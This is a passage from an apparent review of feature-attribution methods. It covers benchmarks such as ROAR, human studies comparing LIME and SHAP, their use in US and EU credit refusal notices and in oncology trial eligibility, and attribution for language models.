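*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, because ROAR scores a series of retrained models. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly explains that the accuracy a new network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered data.

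Redundancy among neighbouring pixels may also affect which methods do well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small colour photographs. For Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and smoothing the map from the paper's own method improved that method's result. One likely reason is that a retrained network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a whole missing region. If so, Integrated Gradients could have done poorly even if the original network relied on the pixels that the method ranked highly.

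Retraining can also give the model a new clue to the class. If a method removes differently shaped regions from images of cats and dogs, the retrained model can tell the classes apart by the shape of the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how this link between mask and label can keep accuracy high even when the removed pixels were informative. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes an alternative that needs less, and notes that earlier work had found low agreement among the measures that do not retrain.

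### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks control more of these settings but still rarely test the direction of an effect. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares image attributions on nine measures, including deletion, insertion and the correlation between the summed scores of random groups of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. Every measure that removes pixels replaces them with the average colour of the training images. This makes the measures consistent with one another, but they share any bias towards methods that suit that replacement. The benchmark leaves out infidelity, the measure most relevant to questions about the size of a change.

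*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares a new method with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and gradient × input on tabular data. It first takes the absolute value of every score and rescales the scores to add up to 1. This makes the methods' importance scores comparable but removes their signs, so the comparison does not penalize a method that always gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong.

*XAI-Units* (2025) instead builds small models by hand, so that the right attribution follows from the design. It tests LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods on 1,000 inputs per dataset, and repeats the tests on trained models. Each dataset has a default measure suited to the behaviour built into its model. Using handmade models avoids unrealistic inputs, but someone still has to decide what the right attribution is. A what-if question doesn't require that decision, because running the model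 on the changed input gives the answer, even if the model is handmade.

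## Experiments in which people predict a model's outputs

The computer experiments above applied a fixed rule to every list of scores, such as taking a positive score to mean "up". People choose their own rules, forget what they have seen and fill gaps with general knowledge. Researchers therefore measure an explanation's simulatability, which is how much it improves people's predictions of the model's outputs.

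### What a simulation test has to control

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes an early variant of counterfactual simulation in which people saw the whole model instead of an explanation. They could predict the output for an edited input when the model was a decision tree or a logistic regression, but not when it was a neural network.

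People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well without any explanation. In Hase and Bansal's experiments, participants who had seen no explanations were right 63% of the time about edited inputs and 70% about new ones, where guessing would give 50%. A study therefore has to compare how accurately people predict from the same examples with and without explanations. It also has to balance its questions so that participants can't do better than guessing by always answering with the true label or always expecting no change. Hase and Bansal did this by choosing inputs on which the model was right half the time and edits that changed its output half the time.

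Experimenters have to hide the explanation of the changed input, because it can reveal the model's output. LIME includes the output of its fitted line, and SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus the average output. Chen and colleagues trained software agents to predict an income model's output for a person. After 1,000 examples, the agents were right 88.7% of the time from the person's features alone, 99.3% with the SHAP scores for that person and 100% with LIME. An agent can reach this accuracy by adding up the scores, so the result is not evidence that SHAP helps anyone predict outputs for other inputs.

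A reader may also predict the model's outputs correctly while ignoring the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use language models as readers.

### Five explanations, two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000.

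For the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. For the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original inputs.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and anchors (rules under which the output usually stays the same). The "decision boundary" explanation was a counterfactual explanation that also listed the steps leading to the changed input. The "prototype" explanation showed a similar case that the network had learned, and the "composite" combined the other four. Ten participants took a second test with a different kind of explanation and the other type of data. The table gives the change in accuracy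 in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last two columns regroup the responses in the first two.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
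| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance, so neither is secure. LIME's gain on tabular data also combines forward and counterfactual questions. For counterfactual questions alone, across both kinds of data, its interval runs from −5 to +16 points, so LIME may not have helped with them at all. The decision boundary explanation's interval is just as wide. The prototype explanations came from a separate network that classifies by similarity to stored cases, so they cannot be used to explain an existing model.

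Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in accuracy to the explanations, but they had no control group that took the test twice without them. Practice could therefore explain part of a gain, though it can't have had much effect, because accuracy changed little in most conditions.

One film review shows how LIME can fail on a what-if question. The network classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. LIME's linear model had a baseline of 0.91 and gave five words weights below 0.04 each. Based on these weights, replacing three of the five words should have made little difference, but the edit changed the network's prediction to negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

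Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the output. On tabular data, the composite got the second-highest rating, 5.1, although it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tabular data. A small association is possible, but a developer could not use ratings like these to find out which explanation works.

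### LIME against SHAP on one what-if question

Kumar and colleagues' critique of Shapley values prompted Chen and colleagues to test SHAP, which Hase and Bansal did not test. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model's output rises when one particular feature rises and the other stays the same.

Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether making it longer would raise its price. The prices came from models trained on saddle-shaped surfaces:

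price = 30 ± [(height − a)² − (length − b)²]

Each surface had its own randomly chosen sign and its own a and b between 10 and 15. If the sign is plus, the price rises with length up to b and then falls, and a minus sign reverses this. For each surface, Chen and colleagues trained a separate ensemble of decision trees on 5,000 points without noise and took one question from it. There were 10,000 surfaces, so nobody could learn the answers by memorising one model.

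They first trained software agents, small neural networks that received the measurements, the price and the feature scores. Then they recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 20 to each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

One condition used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. A feature's score is the height of its curve compared with the average.

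| Scores shown | Agents, 4 training examples | Agents, 100 | Agents, 1,000 | People, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 56.0% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

The agents' high early accuracy with LIME depended on their design. When Chen and colleagues used tree-based agents instead, accuracy with LIME was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. With SHAP, these agents' accuracy was still only 58% after 1,000 examples.

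People with LIME did clearly better than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Some of the published p-values don't fit the means. For example, the p-value for SHAP against no explanation is larger than the one for GAM against no explanation, although the difference in means is also larger. LIME's lead over every other group is still significant when recalculated from the means and standard deviations.

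Results varied widely in the LIME group, with a standard deviation between people of 28 points, twice that of the SHAP group. Chen and colleagues think that many LIME participants, but not all, worked out how to use the scores. They only had to answer yes if the score for length was positive.

The interval for SHAP, from 35% to 48%, lies below the 50% expected from guessing. The design does not explain this, because on these surfaces a positive SHAP score for length goes with a rising price exactly as often as with a falling one. The particular questions or the small group may be responsible, so it is safe to conclude only that SHAP did not help.

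### How far the task favoured LIME

The task suits LIME very well. Suppose the sign is plus and b is 12. Lengths of 11 and 13 are both one unit from the peak, so SHAP gives each a score of about +7.3. But extra length raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. LIME's slopes of +2 and −2 show this difference directly.

Because of this symmetry, a reader can learn at most whether the price peaks or bottoms out at b and how far the item's length is from b. The reader can't tell which side of b the length is on unless one of the two possible values of b falls outside the range from 10 to 15. With the lengths that Chen and colleagues used (11.25 to 13.75), this happens a quarter of the time. The reader has to guess in the other cases, so even someone who read the SHAP scores perfectly would be right only 62.5% of the time, which is worse than the average person did with LIME. The agents' accuracy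 of 64.9%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, is consistent with this limit.

GAM scores fail for the same reason. They describe an additive model exactly, but each score is the height of a curve, not its slope.

The answer key is also based on the slope. Chen and colleagues took the correct answers from the formula for the surface, after checking on plots that the trained models were close to it, and they didn't specify in the question how much longer the item would be. If b is 12 and an item is 11.9 long, the answer in the key is that the price rises, although adding a full unit of length would lower it. A test with a stated increase would have been harder for LIME near the turning point.

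For agents to reach 99.7%, LIME must have fitted lines to the measurements themselves instead of using the standard software's default bins. With those defaults, the two bins on either side of a symmetric surface's peak would get the same score, and no agent could predict that accurately from such scores. Developers who leave binning on are therefore unlikely to get these results.

The comparison is still fair, because people do ask which way an output would move, and SHAP users had no reliable way to answer. But the surfaces bend within the range of the questions about as often as they could, and the surface of a lender's model may bend much less. Chen and colleagues left out counterfactual explanations because the nearest input with the desired output may differ in height but not in length, which would not answer a question about length.

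### When SHAP helped

The ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues changed the task. In a second study, 80 workers had to decide whether the data behind an income model contained an error, in which some high earners' missing ages had been filled in as 38, the average. Workers given SHAP were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those given GAM scores, 48.0% for LIME and 40.7% for only the model's predictions.

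Participants in this second study saw plots of each feature's scores against its values for 1,000 people, rather than one list of scores. Odd scores at age 38 stand out in such a plot. The plots also show roughly how a feature's contribution rises and falls, which a single SHAP score can't. SHAP might therefore have done better on the furniture question if participants had seen such a plot, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

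### Flipping the explanation without flipping the model

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used another kind of what-if task, in which participants had to change a neural network's decision about a wine or a mushroom by moving one slider. Each item had six features, and neutral labels ("Type 1" and "Type 2") kept participants from using what they knew about wine or poisonous mushrooms.

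The explanations were simple models that approximated the network across all inputs, not only near one input. One group saw the weights of a linear model, a second saw a small decision tree, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The study included 340 people, after a comprehension test excluded another 300. Each participant made 40 forward predictions and then 40 counterfactual changes, half of them with the explanation on screen.

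With weights, people can do this task by arithmetic. In a pilot with 24 students, one student saw that the mushroom's total had to fall by 290 and that height had a weight of 90. He divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and considered reducing the height by 4. This calculation works because a weight is how much the total changes per unit of a feature, whereas dividing by a SHAP score would have given a meaningless number.

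On the wine data, participants given weights succeeded in 43.6% of counterfactual trials, and those given rules in 26.8%. On the mushroom data, where the relationships are less linear, the two groups did not differ significantly. For forward predictions about mushrooms, participants were more accurate with rules than with weights when they could see the explanations (78.7% against 65.6%), but accuracy with rules dropped to 63.9% when they had to rely on memory. Accuracy with weights was about the same in both conditions.

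Even the better result on wine means that most attempts failed, and one reason is that participants were aiming at the wrong target. Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model, a simulation of how people remember and apply explanations, and fitted it to each participant. It let them count how often a strategy would flip the explanation's prediction and how often it would flip the network's. These are the simulated results with the explanation visible:

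| Strategy | Wine: flips explanation | Wine: flips network | Mushrooms: flips explanation | Mushrooms: flips network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: cross a threshold in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Weights: calculate the change | 57.0% | 47.3% | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Weights: estimate the change by feel | 55.8% | 50.3% | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| Repeat an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% | 43.0% | 32.7% |

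The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the original items, yet for wine, crossing a threshold in the tree changed the tree's prediction almost twice as often as the network's. A successful edit moves an item just past the explanation's boundary, where a small error in the boundary matters most. In the simulations, edits that moved items further past the boundary succeeded more often. High agreement on existing cases is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will support advice about changing them.

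The percentages come from a simulation whose accuracy across conditions correlated with real participants' accuracy at 0.72, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study also lacked a control group that saw no explanations. Participants in the trials without explanations had already seen them in other trials, so the results compare rules with weights but don't compare either with having no explanation.

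### Why the studies disagree

"Understanding" a model can mean being able to do different tasks, and an explanation can help with one and be useless for another. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, people took nearly two minutes to answer a counterfactual question, about 50 seconds to predict an output, and less than 40 seconds to spot an error. They were also less accurate on counterfactual questions, perhaps because each one required several predictions in a row.

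Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found that an explanation helped people estimate house prices without measurably improving their predictions of the model's outputs. The 236 participants saw no explanation (the control group), feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. In the first round, they also saw the model's price and estimated the true one. Only the group shown ranges was significantly closer to the true price than the control group. In the second round, participants predicted the model's prices for new houses without seeing its price or any explanation, and no group did better than the control group.

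The first round therefore doesn't show that ranges helped people understand the model. People could also have come closer to the true price by trusting the model's price more, and the group with ranges later chose the model over their own judgement more often. For single counterfactuals, Röber and colleagues cite five earlier studies that found better performance on objective tasks and three that did not confirm this, with one study on both lists.

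The number of features and the wording of the instructions also matter. In Chen and colleagues' pilot studies, people struggled with three or more features, so the final version had only two. Early instructions defined a positive score as one that contributes to a high price. Several participants took this to mean that a positive score for length makes the price rise with length, and they used that rule instead of learning from the feedback. Chen and colleagues then shortened the definition. The final study therefore shows what people can learn from scores with practice, but a loan applicant would read something closer to the wording they removed.

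Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people charts with highlighted regions that supposedly determined a simulated classifier's decision. The highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even after practice with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The study tested only forward simulation, but its results suggest that a small gain on an automated measure of faithfulness may make no difference to readers.

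Explanations that are easier to read can lead to more mistakes. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people understood what explanations stated but often failed to notice what the explanations left out, especially with the most readable kinds, such as feature importance. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but misled people less.

Adding more explanations does not reliably correct a misreading. When Xuan and colleagues gave their nine interviewees access to more explanations through a dashboard and a chatbot, some kept their earlier conclusions about the first chart. The researchers then changed the chatbot to point out what the chart cannot show, and why, before offering an explanation that answers the question, such as a curve of the model's output as one feature varies. In an online study with 316 people, the new version significantly improved their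 ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation does not support. The study measured only how well people understood the explanations. It did not test whether they could predict the model's output for a changed application, which is harder than recognising an unsupported conclusion.

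## Attributions used to advise on credit refusals and clinical trial rules

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why. Many lenders that use machine learning compute SHAP or LIME scores for the application, pick the highest-scoring features and turn each one into a standard phrase in a letter. Unlike the participants in the experiments above, the applicant gets no practice questions or feedback, and she may spend months acting on the letter. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often the highest-scoring features include one that the applicant could change to get the loan.

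### What a US refusal notice has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and disclosing more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no clear connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car.

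However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice can therefore omit the direction and size of the change that would help the applicant.

The CFPB accepts various ways of choosing the reasons for a credit refusal and describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and select the factors on which she falls furthest short. For a scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are exactly the SHAP scores with the same people as the baseline. SHAP therefore fits the regulation well, but the regulation calls for a comparison with other people, not for the effect of a change.

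The two averages can also produce different reasons for the same refusal. The loan applicant from the first section, with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, falls short of the average applicant only on salary. Suppose that applicants who barely pass average $80,000 in salary and $29,000 in balance. Compared with them, she is 5,000 points short on salary and 20,000 short on balance, because a dollar of balance counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. Balance then becomes the main reason. The lender could defend either notice, but she couldn't learn from either one that $5,000 more in the bank would be enough to pass.

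The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*: the amendment ended liability for neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these affects the duty to give reasons.

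### The European right to an explanation

European law comes closer to requiring an answer to a what-if question. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too weak. The firm that made the assessment told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

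The CJEU held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court said it might be enough, for example, to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

That is an answer to a what-if question, which a counterfactual explanation gives for one variation but a list of SHAP scores does not. The court only suggested this form of explanation, however. It left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in this case, and did not specify which variations a company should describe.

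Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention variations in the data. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions do not apply.

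The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so a refused applicant may have trouble relying on it before the classification rules apply.

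### The share of changes that work

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing features by a responsiveness score instead of an attribution score:

responsiveness of feature j = share of the feasible changes to j that lead to approval

A change is feasible only if the applicant could make it, which rules out becoming younger. It must also include any unavoidable side effects: an applicant who gains a year of account history also gets a year older.

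In one example, a model refuses credit to a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. She can pay off loans or find a guarantor.

| Change to the application | Model's decision |
|---|---|
| Two loans instead of three | Approve |
| One loan | Refuse |
| No loans | Approve |
| Three loans, with a guarantor | Approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans lead to approval, so that feature scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature also leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

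A score of 1 is a complete answer for one feature, since every feasible change to it works. The score of 2/3 is less helpful, because she can learn from it that paying off loans can work, but not that she would be refused again if she paid off exactly two. The lender has to run the model on all four altered applications to compute the scores, so it could send her the table without running the model again.

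If every feature scores 0, either no feasible change leads to approval or the applicant has to change several features together.

### Results on three credit datasets

Cheon and colleagues used three credit datasets: home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO (5,842 people), the German credit data (1,000) and the public Give Me Some Credit dataset (120,268). They converted most features into yes-or-no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least 5,000, so they could check every feasible change. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, another model built from many decision trees. For each refused applicant they listed the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, then repeated this after removing features that nobody can change.

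The table gives percentages of refused applicants. The last four columns show how often the list included at least one feature that could flip the decision by itself.

| Data and model | No recourse | One feature could be enough | LIME | SHAP | LIME, filtered | SHAP, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
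| FICO, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| German, random forest | 28.6 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 23.4 | 35.4 |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.5 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 44.0 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 43.5 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 79.0 |
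| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

For the logistic regression on the FICO data, 92.7% of LIME lists and 77.3% of SHAP lists contained no feature that could change the decision on its own. This is only partly due to the attribution methods. Of the refused applicants, 22.2% had no recourse and another 36.8% needed to change at least two features together, so no list of separate features could have helped these 59.0%. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP listed such a feature for a little over half and LIME for fewer than one in five.

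The results for the German data depend heavily on what Cheon and colleagues treated as changeable. They allowed changes to only 9 of the 36 features and fixed the size and length of the loan. But an applicant can ask for a smaller loan, and the causal search described earlier produced that recommendation on the same data. If the loan's size and length could change, fewer applicants would lack recourse, and some of the lists might look better. In other respects the study's design favors the lists, because it applies the same constraints to everybody and a particular applicant may face further obstacles.

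### Why removing unchangeable features was not enough

One remedy is to filter out features that people cannot change, such as age. This had the largest effect on the German data, where most features counted as fixed. On the FICO data with logistic regression, it raised SHAP's success rate only from 22.7% to 29.7%, although 41.0% was possible.

The filter doesn't help applicants who need to change several features at once or who have no recourse. It also removes only features that nobody can change, so it keeps some that a particular applicant can't change. For example, the Give Me Some Credit data record income as three yes-or-no features, for at least 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 a month, and the study allows income only to rise. Someone who earns 12,000 a month already has a yes on all three and can't change any of them, but the filter leaves them on her list.

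Even if she can change a feature, changing it may not get her over the threshold. SHAP may give salary the most negative score because her salary is far below average, even though the largest raise she could get would still leave her below the threshold. The filter also keeps the list at four features even when fewer would be enough. Only 0.2% of the filtered SHAP lists for this model consisted entirely of features that could each flip the decision.

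The nonlinearity behind the impossibility theorem explains little of these failures. A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so a feature pushes the decision in the same direction for everyone. A lender could report every direction correctly and still send most applicants a list of changes that would not get them approved. Whether a decision flips depends on the threshold and on how much the applicant can change, and neither LIME nor SHAP takes these into account.

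### Why LIME did worse than SHAP

LIME clearly beat SHAP in the furniture test, but here it did worse in seven of the nine comparisons. The furniture test gave credit for a correct sign, whereas this one checks only whether a useful feature ranked in the top four. LIME's slopes are also of little use when almost every feature is binary.

Cheon and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their figures show part of the reason. On the FICO data with logistic regression, filtering out features that nobody can change reduced the gap from 15.4 percentage points to 6.5, so listing those features accounted for more than half of LIME's disadvantage there.

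The way the two methods score yes-or-no features may explain some of the rest. Suppose a model adds 10 points for a yes on feature A and 12 for a yes on feature B, and 90% of people have a yes on each. An applicant has a no on A and a yes on B. LIME compares each answer with its opposite and gives scores of about −10 for A and +12 for B. SHAP compares her answers with the population's and gives 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −9 for A and 12 × (1 − 0.9) = +1.2 for B. LIME ranks B higher by size, although she already has the better answer on it. SHAP ranks A higher, and a yes on A would raise her score. Comparing applicants with the population makes SHAP a poor guide to direction, but it can help find what is unusual about a refused applicant.

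This explanation is our own, and it assumes that the lists ignore the signs of the scores, as Cheon and colleagues' plots of feature rankings do. If so, the table may somewhat understate how well both methods would work for a lender, who would leave out features that counted in an applicant's favour when looking for reasons to refuse her.

### Lists without directions or amounts

A list of features can include the right one and still lead to the wrong change. To study this, Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost on a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept the continuous features as numbers, and explained 23,459 refusals.

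SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations. Changing income alone could secure approval in only 20.6% of those, and in 10.7% of cases income had to fall. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would get the loan only if he earned at least 581 less. A refusal letter that gives "monthly income" as a reason would almost certainly lead him to try to earn more.

An applicant can change a feature by too much as well as too little. One applicant was using 0.99 of their available credit, and would be approved if they reduced this share to below 0.504 or to between 0.651 and 0.677, so reducing it to 0.66 would work but reducing it further to 0.55 would not. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained at least one feature that could flip the decision alone, kept flipping it at every value past some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect. No list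 consisted entirely of such features.

The exact rates are less certain than those in the table because Cheon and colleagues could no longer check every possible value. They drew 500 feasible changes per feature, with a limit of about 3 million for monthly income. If they drew incomes uniformly at random up to that limit, all 500 draws would miss a given band 5,000 wide more than 40% of the time. Some features the study counts as useless may therefore work over a realistic range. This does not affect the individual examples, which come from running the model on the changed application.

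### Advice and reasons serve different purposes

Lists based on responsiveness scores contain, by definition, only features that can flip the decision. For the FICO logistic regression, such lists would name 2.3 features on average and go to only 41.0% of refused applicants. Cheon and colleagues suggest that when an applicant has no recourse, the lender withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator.

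A US lender could not adopt this suggestion as it stands, because it must disclose every principal reason, including any the applicant can't change. There is a good case for that rule, since an applicant who learns that the lender counted a bankruptcy against her can object that she never went bankrupt, and one who learns that her age mattered can ask whether that was legal. A notice could list both the reasons for the refusal and the changes that would reverse it. An attribution method may be adequate for the first list, but the lender can justify the second only by running the model with those changes.

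### Relaxing the entry rules for cancer trials

Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, used Shapley values to advise on which exclusions from clinical trials are necessary. Trials exclude many patients, for example because of their laboratory results. The researchers' software, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a completed trial by selecting health records of patients who meet its entry criteria and comparing how long those on each treatment survived. They applied it to trials for advanced lung cancer, using the records of 61,094 patients.

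The output in this case is a hazard ratio rather than a prediction for one person. It compares the death rate under the new treatment with the rate under the alternative, so a lower number favours the new treatment. The trial's entry criteria serve as the features. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, a review, defines a criterion's Shapley value as its average effect on the hazard ratio when it is added to each possible combination of the other criteria.

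Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example of the what-if reading they criticise. They quote a sentence in which Liu and colleagues take Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion "had no effect" on the hazard ratio. A small example with made-up numbers shows how this inference could be wrong.

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
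| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.85 |

If a trial has no other eligibility criteria, adding criterion A lowers the hazard ratio by 0.05. If it already uses criterion B, adding A raises the ratio by 0.05. These two effects average to zero, so A's Shapley value is zero. But dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the hazard ratio from 0.85 to 0.80.

The criticism of the sentence is fair, but the error in this example comes from interaction between the criteria, not from the impossibility theorem. The theorem's proof needs room to change the model away from the input, so Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous features and expect it to extend to features with more than a few values. A criterion has only two values, because it either applies or doesn't. If a trial had only one criterion, that criterion's Shapley value would be exactly the effect of adding it.

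Liu and colleagues also relaxed the criteria and reran the analysis on the larger group of patients, rather than relying on the scores alone. The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. Trial Pathfinder directly computes the hazard ratio for whatever group a set of criteria selects, as Siranosian (2022) describes in *A conversation with James Zou*, an interview with one of the developers. The main conclusion, that trials could admit many more patients without weakening the apparent benefit, therefore depends on the recomputed ratio and would hold even if some of the Shapley values were misleading.

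Some evidence also suggests that the values did not mislead much. A later study, *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, reports that a simulation of lung cancer criteria, apparently this one, found little variation in hazard ratios between combinations of criteria. If the ratio hardly varies, a Shapley value near zero can't be the result of large effects cancelling out. However, the later study also suggests that doctors tend to recruit healthier patients whatever the criteria. Rerunning the emulation answers a what-if question about past records, but a new trial with relaxed rules could still turn out differently.

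### A shortlist or an answer

The trial researchers used the scores to shortlist criteria to relax, then computed the result of relaxing them. A misleading score might have led them to drop the wrong criterion, but they would have seen any harm to the result in the new hazard ratio. If a lender sends an applicant the top four features without computing the effect of changing them, and the scores are misleading, the applicant is the first to find out, when she is refused again.

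The lender has the model, so it could first check the four yes-or-no features on its SHAP shortlist, changing one at a time, in at most four runs. But testing single changes to all 31 changeable features in the FICO data would be nearly as easy, and it would find every useful one. SHAP's shortlist missed all the useful features for almost half of the applicants who had at least one.

A shortlist could shorten the search more for the 36.8% of applicants who need to change several features together. The 31 changeable features form 465 pairs and 4,495 sets of three, while a list of four features has only 15 combinations of any size. This helps only if the list tends to contain a combination that works, which Cheon and colleagues did not test.

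## Tests with language models

The credit models in the previous section had at most a few dozen features and output a score. A language model may receive thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) as input, and it outputs text, one token at a time. Computing an attribution therefore requires first deciding what counts as a feature, how to remove it, and which number to use as the output.

### Removing parts of a text

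A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) mostly use sentences, because they want to know which parts of the supplied material led a model to make a particular statement. This is different from finding text that supports the statement. If a model misreads an article, one of the article's sentences still caused the mistaken statement, even though none of them supports it.

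ContextCite deletes the sentences it removes, while *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each removed word with a placeholder token. For a model that classifies film reviews, *SPEX* uses the model's score for "positive" as the output. For a model that writes answers, both methods measure how likely the model is to produce its original response from the altered input.

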